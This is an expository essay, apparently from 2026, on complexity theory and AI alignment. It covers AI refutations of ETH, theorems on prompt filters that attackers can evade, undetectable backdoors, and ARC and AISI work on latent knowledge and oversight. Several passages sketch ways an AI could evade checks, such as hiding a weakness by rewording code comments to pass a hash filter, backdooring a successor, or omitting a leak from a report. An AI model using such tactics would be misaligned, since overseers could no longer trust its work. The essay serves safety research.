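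Both companies also published proofs in Lean. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound than its paper, with log log n squared, but either bound refutes ETH. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider checked the Lean statement and found that it expresses the intended result. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published a self-contained 18-page proof, as Cook reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

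### The size at which the new algorithms win

A crossover size is the input size at which a method whose running time grows more slowly becomes faster than the alternative. For the bound above, with natural logarithms, the exponent is smaller than n only when √(ln n) is greater than C · ln ln n. The bound does not specify C. Dias and Lima calculate that if C were 2, the bound would beat exhaustive search only for formulas with more than about 10³² variables. If C were 3, the number would be 10¹²⁶, which is more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

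Dias and Lima then traced the constants through OpenAI's proof and compared the algorithm with exhaustive search. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) traced the constants through Anthropic's proof, but compared the algorithm with the best existing ones.

| Algorithm | Formulas | No proven gain below about |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One clause per variable | 2^33,858 clauses, or 10^10,192 |
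| Anthropic | Any 3-SAT formula | 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables (an estimate) |
| OpenAI | A bounded number of clauses per variable | 2^(10⁹) variables and clauses together |
| OpenAI | Random, with 4.26 clauses per variable | 2^(5 × 10¹¹) variables |

Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reported that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only above 10^10,000 variables. That figure is about right for the first row, where the number of clauses equals the number of variables. It is far too low for 3-SAT in general, because the estimate in the second row has more than 600 billion digits. According to Majdoddin, Anthropic's own paper gives a smaller minimum for its bound in the number of clauses m. That bound beats brute force only when log m exceeds 8,000, so m must have at least 2,400 digits.

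The algorithms wouldn't be usable above these sizes either. On a formula with 10²⁰⁰ variables, a bound with C = 3 would reduce the exponent from 10²⁰⁰ to about 0.86 × 10²⁰⁰, which means far fewer steps but still too many for anyone to finish. Szeider finds that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search at every size that would fit in a computer's memory. On a formula with 100 variables, the method from 1985 is over a billion times faster.

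Majdoddin reduced the crossover in the first row to about 2⁴²⁰ clauses by tightening the analysis and slightly changing the algorithm. But he also proved, using a simplified measure of computation, that no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's can gain on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. A practical improvement would need a different kind of algorithm, and neither result rules one out.

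Conversely, a hardness estimate can weaken greatly in practice without a change in the kind of growth. In July 2026, *some notes about anthropics new results* described an attack on HAWK, an undeployed digital signature scheme that was being evaluated for a future standard. The attack still takes exponential time, but it roughly halves the number of bits of security. A scheme with b bits of security should take about 2ᵇ steps to break. If an attack cut a scheme's security from 128 bits to 64, the time needed to break it at a trillion steps per second would fall from about 10¹⁹ years to seven months.

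### What became of the results built on it

If a theorem has the form "if ETH is true, this problem is hard", the failure of ETH removes the reason for believing that the problem is hard, but doesn't show that it is easy. For some problems, a faster method does follow. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives the example of finding a large set of points in a network with no links between them, which translates into 3-SAT without growing much. If the chosen points must also be connected to one another in some way, the usual translation needs about n log n variables. The new bound then has an exponent of roughly n · √log n · log log n, which is larger than n, so the method gains nothing. Computational Complexity notes that the method gains nothing for the travelling salesman problem either, for the same reason.

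Most of the old limits still hold in a slightly weaker form. Brunner and colleagues replace ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. They prove it equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any constant c below 1. The new algorithms are far from violating this, because n/√log n is eventually much larger than n^c.

One example is finding a round trip through every point of a network that can be drawn without crossing lines. Under ETH, no algorithm for this problem could have a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than √n. Under the older hypothesis, none can have an exponent of n^0.49. The difference matters to theorists, but someone who relied on the ETH result to conclude that large networks are infeasible in the worst case can draw almost the same conclusion from the older hypothesis. Brunner and colleagues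 contrast this with a *WIRED* headline that called decades of research "irrelevant". They also discuss which weaker hypotheses researchers could use if the older one fails too.

An alignment paper that uses the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) to argue that checking a system takes exponential time now rests on a false premise, and its bound would need restating. Results that assume only P ≠ NP, such as the one on verifying neural networks, are unaffected, because P ≠ NP is a weaker assumption that can hold even if ETH is false.

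### How far to trust a conjecture

*Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth for Hyperclique* (2026) lists two other conjectures that were refuted within the same few weeks as ETH. One was a stronger version of ETH. The other was that no algorithm could solve 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, in much fewer than n² steps. Alman and Vassilevska Williams found one that takes about n^1.9992. If the constant factors were equal, the new algorithm would be less than 2% faster on a list of a billion numbers, and it would be twice as fast only on lists of more than about 10³⁷⁶ numbers.

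*Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness* (2026) points out that people usually give two reasons for assuming P ≠ NP: a fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would solve all the others, and researchers with long experience of designing algorithms haven't found one. The paper uses the histories of ETH and 3SUM to show how limited such evidence is. Failed searches are mainly evidence about the methods people tried, and AI systems have begun to try others.

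Researchers have also mistakenly believed that a problem was easier than it is. Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the number of steps needed to multiply large tables of numbers grows with their size, was exactly 2. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that it is 9/4, so multiplication is harder than they believed. Some conjectures about hardness have also been proved. VP ≠ VNP, which was proved the day before, had been regarded as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, Aaronson writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

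P versus NP remains open. These events are a reason to be less certain of the consensus on any unproved statement, but they don't make all conjectures equally doubtful. To refute ETH, an algorithm only needed an exponent that grows more slowly than n, however slightly, whereas refuting P ≠ NP would take a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT.

### Complexity as a limit on AI

Some critics of AI risk have used complexity theory to argue that AI systems can't become much more capable than people. *Complexity no Bar to AI* discusses a version by the writer Ramez Naam. Suppose an entity of intelligence 1 can create one of intelligence 2, and the difficulty of creating an entity grows with the square of its intelligence. If every generation has the same time and hardware, their intelligence levels are 2, 2.8, 3.4, 3.7 and so on, approaching 4 without passing it.

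The arithmetic is right, but the limit depends on the hardware. With ten times the computing power, the same formula gives 40. The square is also an assumption, and we can't get a better figure from complexity theory because nobody has defined "creating intelligence" as a computational problem.

As Gwern reconstructs it, the general argument is that most tasks that matter are in hard complexity classes, so anyone can solve only small cases. The best AI system would therefore solve cases only slightly larger than people can, gain only a slight advantage, and have only a small effect on the world. Gwern rejects every step. Real tasks rarely require an exact answer to the worst case. People can also change the task, for example by putting lines on a warehouse floor so that robots don't need to navigate well. A small advantage in each of many decisions can add up to a large one. Gwern also mentions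 Nathan Myhrvold, who cited computationally hard problems as a reason to expect continued work for people. But chess and Go, his examples of what computers had achieved, are hard in just that way in their general form.

The essay's weakest reply is that better code and more hardware could let an AI system handle inputs twice or ten times as large. A million times more computing power allows inputs 1,000 times as long for a task that takes n² steps, but only 20 more variables for one that really takes 2ⁿ steps. To go much further on the second kind of task, an AI system needs a better method, an approximate answer or easier inputs. The essay also claims that a single false premise defeats the argument. That is true if the conclusion is that AI can have only small effects, but hardness could still stop an AI system from doing one particular thing, such as breaking a well-designed cipher.

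*Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Aaronson's remark that P ≠ NP has no bearing on the differences between humans and machines, because it would plausibly restrict brains as much as computers. Machines can outperform people with imperfect methods, as long as those methods are better than ours.

Van Rooij and colleagues give a more formal argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They define a learning problem in which an engineer can sample pairs of situations and human behaviours from some distribution and must produce a program that behaves similarly. Assuming that NP-complete problems have no efficient randomised algorithms, they prove that no efficient method solves this problem, even if the program only has to do somewhat better than chance. They conclude that creating human-like intelligence by learning from data is intractable.

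Michael Guerzhoy replied later in 2024 that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the distribution. The proof covers a method that must work for every distribution the formal definition allows, including ones built to encode hard problems. An engineer who wants to imitate people needs a method that works for the distribution of human behaviour. That distribution has structure, and particular learning systems may be well suited to it. To repair the proof, someone would have to define what makes behaviour human-like and show that learning is still hard under that restriction.

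The reply is convincing. Nothing in the formal problem is specific to people, so the distributions it allows include labelled pictures of handwritten digits, which small neural networks learn easily. A method that fails on some distributions may succeed on the one that matters, and the theorem doesn't identify the distributions on which the method fails.

### When an adversary picks the input

A system that works on typical inputs can still fail when an attacker chooses the input. But hard inputs help an attacker only if the attacker can find them. P ≠ NP would guarantee that hard formulas exist, but nobody has shown that it would let anyone quickly produce them along with their solutions. Cryptography needs this, because someone with a secret key must be able to quickly generate problems that are infeasible for nearly everyone else to solve. Cryptographic assumptions are therefore stronger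 than P ≠ NP, and almost all of them are false if P = NP.

Ball and colleagues rely on such assumptions in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (ICLR 2026). They study filters, separate programs that inspect prompts before they reach a language model and block harmful requests. They prove that there are language models for which an attacker can easily write prompts that produce harmful output and that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones. If an efficient filter lets through 99% of the harmless prompts, it will also let through very nearly 99% of the attacker's prompts.

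The proof for prompt filters assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that take a chosen amount of time to solve, even with many processors. The assumption matters because the theorem depends on the filter using much less computing power than the model it protects, which a filter must do to be useful. A second theorem describes a natural setting in which filtering a model's output is also infeasible.

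This result differs from the theorems on verifying neural networks, whose hard cases may never occur, because it states that the prompts are easy to write. An attacker can produce as many as they like, so a low failure rate on ordinary traffic is no evidence of safety. The theorem still proves only that some models have this problem, although Ball and colleagues conclude in general terms that external filters can't make a system safe. To apply the theorem to a particular product, somebody would have to show that it covers the product's model, which could become easier as models get better at following complicated instructions. The theorem also doesn't rule out defences that use the model's own internals, which Ball and colleagues recommend pursuing.

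Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir considered a dishonest trainer in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). A backdoor lets whoever holds a secret key change an input slightly and so control the model's answer. They prove two main results, with different assumptions and different scope:

| What the auditor can do | Which models it covers | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
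| Only ask the model questions | Any classifier: a trainer can produce a version with a backdoor that no efficient auditor can tell from the original | Secure digital signatures exist |
| Read all the weights and the training data | Models from certain training methods that use random features | Certain problems about hidden patterns in random-looking data are hard |

In the first case, an auditor can't feasibly find even one input on which the two versions differ, so more testing doesn't help. The second result is more alarming but much narrower, and it doesn't show that a trainer could hide a backdoor in the weights of a large language model in the same way. Neither result implies that honestly trained models contain backdoors.

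Refuting ETH doesn't undermine these theorems. As Popular AI notes, it doesn't automatically defeat modern encryption. Breaking one signature scheme wouldn't undermine the first backdoor theorem either, because that theorem needs only one secure scheme to exist.

Whether worst-case reasoning suits an alignment question depends on who supplies the input. If an AI system may be trying to get something past the checker that approves its code, the checker faces an adversary, and its record on code written by people is a poor guide to how it will perform. An AI system that trains its own successor could be in the same position as the dishonest trainer described by Goldwasser and colleagues. In that case, a developer who can only query the successor couldn't rule out a backdoor, and would have to control or inspect the training.

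## Writing a formal version of an informal oversight problem

Many oversight problems fail the earlier checks because nobody has stated them as computations. A researcher who wants a theorem about such a problem has to write a formal version first, then find out whether solving it would answer the informal question.

### An agent's overnight report

Suppose an AI agent works on a company's software overnight and leaves a one-page report in the morning. The company worries that the report omits something important. Writing a formal version of this worry takes five steps:

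1. Name the inputs and who chooses them. Here they are the report and a log of everything the agent did, say 10,000 lines. The agent writes the report and its actions determine most of the log, so a guarantee has to hold in the worst case.
2. Say what counts as correct. A report is complete if it mentions every line of the log that an engineer, shown that line, would call important.
3. Say what each party can compute and observe. The agent has seen the whole log. The engineer has time to read the report and 100 lines.
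4. State the guarantee. The engineer accepts every complete report, and rejects an incomplete one with probability at least 99%, whatever the agent does.
5. Test the result against the original worry.

As with the 400-passage contract, random checks would usually miss a single omission, but a second AI system that has read the whole log could point to it. A good critic therefore makes the formal problem easy, but the company's problem may still be hard if the definition doesn't fit it well.

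One test of a formal problem is whether solving it would settle the original worry. Suppose the agent read a password at line 212 and sent an email at line 8,040. An engineer shown either line alone would see nothing wrong. A report that mentions neither line therefore counts as complete under the definition, even though the company wouldn't learn from it that its password may have leaked.

Researchers should also look for trivial or useless solutions. An agent that pastes the whole log into its report always satisfies the definition, so the definition needs a limit on the report's length. And if the guarantee didn't require the engineer to accept complete reports, an engineer who rejected every report would satisfy it.

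The formal version must also preserve the difficulty of the informal problem. If the company replaces "important" with a list of twenty commands, such as deleting a file, a text search solves the problem in a fraction of a second, which suggests that the formal version has left out the hard part. A formal version can also add difficulty, as semantic self-verification does by allowing tangled constraints that a developer may never write.

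The last thing to check is whether the definition assumes the judgement it was meant to supply. This definition relies on engineers to recognise an important line in the log when they see it, which is reasonable if the line records a deleted file. If the log is full of code that no engineer can follow, the definition assumes engineers have the ability whose absence created the problem.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

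The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, has worked since 2021 on a harder case called eliciting latent knowledge. The goal is to get a model to report what it knows. In ARC's standard example, a model helps guard a diamond in a vault by predicting what the security camera will show. A thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The video looks normal, but the model may represent the theft internally because that helps it predict the video.

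Developers want to train a reporter, an add-on that reads the model's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on cases where they know the answer. A reporter that translates the model's knowledge will get all of these right, but so will one that predicts what a person watching the video would say. The two reporters give different answers only when the video fools people, which is when developers need the reporter to be right.

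Most of the formal version is easy to write. The inputs are the model's weights, its internal state and a question, and the developers can read all of them. But the correct answer depends on what the model knows, which nobody has defined, so the task is limited by specification. If developers define the correct answer as whatever a person would say after watching the video, they assume the judgement the reporter was meant to supply and select the wrong reporter. The two-oracle model of debate represents a model's knowledge as a machine oracle, but gives no way to find the oracle's answers inside a network.

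ARC looked for a way to avoid defining knowledge. Usually the model predicts a picture of a diamond because there is a diamond in the vault. If developers had an explanation of those predictions, they could flag any case where the model makes the same prediction but the explanation doesn't apply. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection, and it requires defining what an explanation is instead.

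### Heuristic arguments

A short proof can explain why something is true, but proofs about large networks are rarely available. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), an ARC paper, explores whether a weaker kind of argument, called a heuristic argument, could be used instead. A heuristic argument treats two quantities as independent until somebody points out a connection between them.

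For example, suppose a circuit outputs 1 when both "a and b" and "not a and c" are true. Each part is true for a quarter of all inputs, so if we treat them as independent, we estimate that the circuit outputs 1 for one input in sixteen. Someone then points out that a and not a can't both be true, and the estimate drops to zero. Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument can be sound given what it considers and still be overturned by a better one.

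ARC wanted an algorithm, called a heuristic estimator, that takes a quantity and a set of such arguments and returns an estimate. ARC acknowledges in the paper that an algorithm that runs the circuit on random inputs and averages the results also satisfies its definition, which it did not intend. That algorithm, applied to the vault, would estimate how often the model predicts a picture of a diamond without giving any reason for the predictions.

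### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

ARC's plan also assumes that explanations exist. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, there should be an explanation, even if it fell short of a proof. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) restates the principle for circuits as the claim that if a circuit behaves surprisingly, a short deductive argument explains why. ARC had formulated a precise version in 2023, which Eric Neyman published in 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

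The conjecture is about reversible circuits, in which every gate is a one-to-one function, so that no two inputs give the same output. Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. C has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. According to the conjecture, there is a polynomial-time algorithm V that takes C and a string of advice π, such that:

- for every C with property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
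- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

A circuit is extremely unlikely to have property P by luck. For n = 20, about a trillion inputs (2⁴⁰) end in 20 zeros, and if the circuit behaves like a random permutation, each has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of giving an output that also ends in 20 zeros. We should therefore expect about a million such outputs, and the chance of getting none is about e^(−2ⁿ), or 10^−455,000. Neyman suggests building random circuits from n² layers of n gates. There are fewer than 10^70,000 such circuits at this size, so we shouldn't expect even one to have P by luck. Some circuits do have P for an obvious reason, such as one that flips every bit and so turns the final zeros into ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with P has some such structure, which a short piece of advice can describe.

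V can accept circuits that lack P. For example, a circuit might leave its first n bits alone and scramble the other 2n with no apparent pattern. The same kind of estimate gives such a circuit about a 37% chance of having P. V must accept every such circuit that has P, and if the untouched bits are the only structure it can detect, it will also accept those that lack P.

Without this leeway, V would have to reject every circuit that lacks P, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = co-NP, which ARC, like most theorists, believes is false. This is because deciding P is co-NP-hard. Given any formula with n variables, we can build a reversible circuit that flips its last n bits exactly when its first n bits don't satisfy the formula. That circuit has P exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula.

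ARC tried simpler versions first, and each failed a test of fidelity.

| Surprising property | What was wrong with the version |
|---|---|
| A random network of points contains far too many triangles | ARC found that the principle is true here, but for an uninteresting reason, because networks of this kind are too simple |
| A circuit with one output bit always outputs 1 | V can try a few random inputs and needs no advice. Many random circuits are constant anyway, so the property isn't surprising |
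| A circuit from 2n bits to n bits never outputs all zeros | Trying inputs no longer works, but random circuits still don't behave like random functions |

*Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) formalises Gowers's idea by requiring a reasonably efficient proof of the coincidence. ARC's requirement is weaker, because V needs only enough evidence to distinguish the circuit from nearly all random ones.

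In the comments on the conjecture, a sceptic argued that most mathematical truths have no shorter explanation than "we checked". An arbitrary small program might stop after exactly 100 steps for no deeper reason. The reply was that such facts aren't surprising enough to count, because the principle covers only events too unlikely to happen even once among all the candidates. For example, ten bits can pick out about 1,000 possible events, and if each has a 1% chance, about ten will happen by luck. Neyman also reported experiments on small reversible circuits, in which those with property P had obvious structure. This result is encouraging, but small circuits have little room for structure that is hard to find.

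The conjecture still appears to be open, and AISI lists proving it among the problems it would like complexity theorists to solve. A proof may not exist even if the conjecture is true. Neyman expects the conjecture to be independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, because he doubts that anyone could rule out a circuit that has P by luck. Refuting the conjecture would also be hard, because it would separate NP from co-NP, and so the class P from NP. If NP equalled co-NP, V could check a real proof of P for every circuit that has it, and the conjecture would be true as long as random circuits rarely have P. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that, with one extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself.

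ARC would learn more from a refutation than from a proof. Neyman writes that if the conjecture is false, ARC may lose confidence that networks are explainable in its sense and change direction. If it is true, short advice exists for circuits with P, but finding it could be infeasible. Most cryptographers believe that programmers can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its behaviour. For a scrambled circuit, the advice could include the original circuit and the scrambler's random choices, which V could check by repeating the scrambling, but someone who has only the scrambled version couldn't work them out.

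### Estimates that don't rely on samples

ARC's work in 2026 has concentrated on a more practical goal, which *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) describes as outperforming random sampling. The paper gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only when three independent conditions hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The catastrophe's probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so measuring it by running the model on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs. A researcher who knows that the conditions are independent can estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

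Their matching sampling principle generalises this. For every network design M there should be an estimator G, and for every setting θ of the network's weights an explanation π about as long as θ, such that for every tolerance ε:

- G takes about as long as running the network 1/ε² times;
- G's squared error is on average no larger than the error from averaging 1/ε² random samples;
- G is "mechanistic".

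In the first version, π could just state the answer and G could copy it. Neyman and colleagues fixed this by giving the network a second input, c, and requiring G to be accurate on average over random choices of c, so one number written in advance is no longer enough.

The word "mechanistic" still has no formal definition. Roughly, it means that G may never extrapolate from behaviour it has checked to behaviour it hasn't. Suppose G has a rough argument that a network's average output is 0, then tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 each time. Without a structural reason to expect 1s elsewhere, G should estimate the average as 100/2ⁿ, whereas a sampling method would estimate it as 1. ARC's researchers can usually agree on whether an algorithm is mechanistic, but the principle depends on their judgement.

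Another variant deals with explanations that exist but are infeasible to find. It requires an algorithm that builds π while the network trains and takes about as long as training does. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer connects this to scrambled programs. Reading a finished network may be hopeless in the worst case, so ARC plans to record structure as training creates it.

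The results so far concern networks without such structure. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) presents a method that estimates the average output of a wide network with random weights more accurately than sampling, without running the network. Hilton compares this to part of the base case in a proof by induction, and he expects the inductive step, which would cover trained networks, to be much harder. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to problems such as counting the satisfying assignments of random formulas, which also involve nothing learned.

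Even complete success would leave much of the original question open. The plan is to train a model until its estimated probability of catastrophe is tiny, which requires a program that recognises catastrophic outputs. Neyman and colleagues acknowledge that a model smarter than this detector could fool it, and they mostly set that problem aside. In the vault example, this corresponds to a detector that reports a diamond because one appears in the photograph. Mechanistic anomaly detection was supposed to help with this, but Winer writes that nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture and that ARC has mostly deprioritised it. ARC has made its statements about estimation much more precise, but the part closest to eliciting latent knowledge has no formal version.

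### Problems posed to complexity theorists

ARC spent years working from one worry, while AISI has published a list of problems for outside theorists and stated the worry behind each. The same tests can be applied to several of these problems.

Honesty is one example of an informal goal that is hard to formalise. Current theorems about prover-estimator debate can show that the prover's answers are mostly correct, but they don't constrain the debate's output on a question that nobody can answer reliably. AISI would like a guarantee that the model gives its best guess. Its first attempt at a definition is that no small circuit C(x) should do much better than chance at telling the model's correct runs from its incorrect ones. A model that lies about one recognisable topic would fail this test, so the definition captures an important part of honesty, but it doesn't refer to what the model knows.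 If C sees only the question x, as the notation suggests, a model that tosses a coin for every answer passes, because nothing in the question predicts which answers will be wrong. Letting C see the answer as well would catch coin-tossing on easy questions, but on questions too hard for a small circuit, a model could know the answer, toss a coin anyway and still count as honest.

Another problem is how to stop a model that can choose among many acceptable solutions from using that freedom for its own purposes. AISI mentions hashing as an obvious way to remove the freedom. A hash function turns any text into a string of bits that looks random, and developers could accept a solution only if its hash begins with, say, 20 zeros, which is true of about one text in a million. This shrinks the set of choices but doesn't distinguish wording from substance, so a model could keep a particular weakness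 in a program and reword the comments until the hash passes. Twenty places with two possible wordings each give about a million versions, and on average one of them will pass. AISI points out this flaw itself and asks how to isolate the elements of a solution that matter.

AISI also asks when several pieces of evidence are independent. The formal version in prover-estimator debate preserves the value of redundant evidence but assumes the evidence is independent. An overseer would most want to establish that independence, especially when an AI system has supplied all the evidence. AISI asks how to test for independence in practice, and whether debate could also settle disputes about it. Using debate this way could be circular, unless some of those disputes can be settled without assuming independence again.

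### The case against formalising early

People are drawn to formal problems because they can tell when they have made progress, even on the wrong problem. One commenter on the no-coincidence conjecture argued that explaining a network's behaviour on its training data isn't the hard part of alignment. The commenter thought it would be harder to recognise catastrophic outputs, convince others that they are catastrophic, and learn about situations that no dataset covers. ARC's results on random networks don't answer this objection.

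ARC has since described an example of its own in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) wanted a completely formal substitute for the word "mechanistic". After t random samples, the squared error of the average is proportional to 1/t, so the errors add up in proportion to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. They conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better, so that its errors add up to a finite total. AI systems could then have searched for mechanistic estimators by looking for any method with a finite total.

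After about six months, when the paper was nearly ready, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which ARC verified in Lean. It refutes a version of the conjecture in which the computation has access to a random oracle, and it means the main version is very likely false, but it does not refute the matching sampling principle. The substitute also failed to capture the informal problem. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which try evenly spread inputs instead of random ones, often achieve a finite total too, but they still assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Hilton and colleagues estimate that the work took about a person-year and call it a strategic mistake, even given what they knew at the time.

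A wrong definition can still show what was missing. ARC learned from its failed attempts that random sampling had to be infeasible as a solution, that an explanation must do more than state the answer, and that beating sampling doesn't make a method mechanistic. While the ideas were informal, people could agree with all of them without noticing these gaps. Precise statements also let outsiders contribute. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) invites anyone to improve on ARC's estimates for random networks. The contest starts with networks of eight hidden layers, each 256 units wide, though ARC expects to change this set-up. Later rounds will have at least $100,000 in prizes. Nobody could run such a contest for eliciting latent knowledge, because the judges would have no way to score the entries.

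ARC's example counts more against spending a long time on a formal problem than against writing one down. Hilton and colleagues call the work a mistake mainly because it was predictable that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving the problem. A researcher can now write a definition, look for trivial solutions by hand, and give any conjecture that survives to an AI system to prove or refute. Researchers' time is better spent checking whether the definition captures what people mean by "knows" or "mechanistic", which no proof can establish. Since the counterexample, ARC has put more of its effort into conceptual work.
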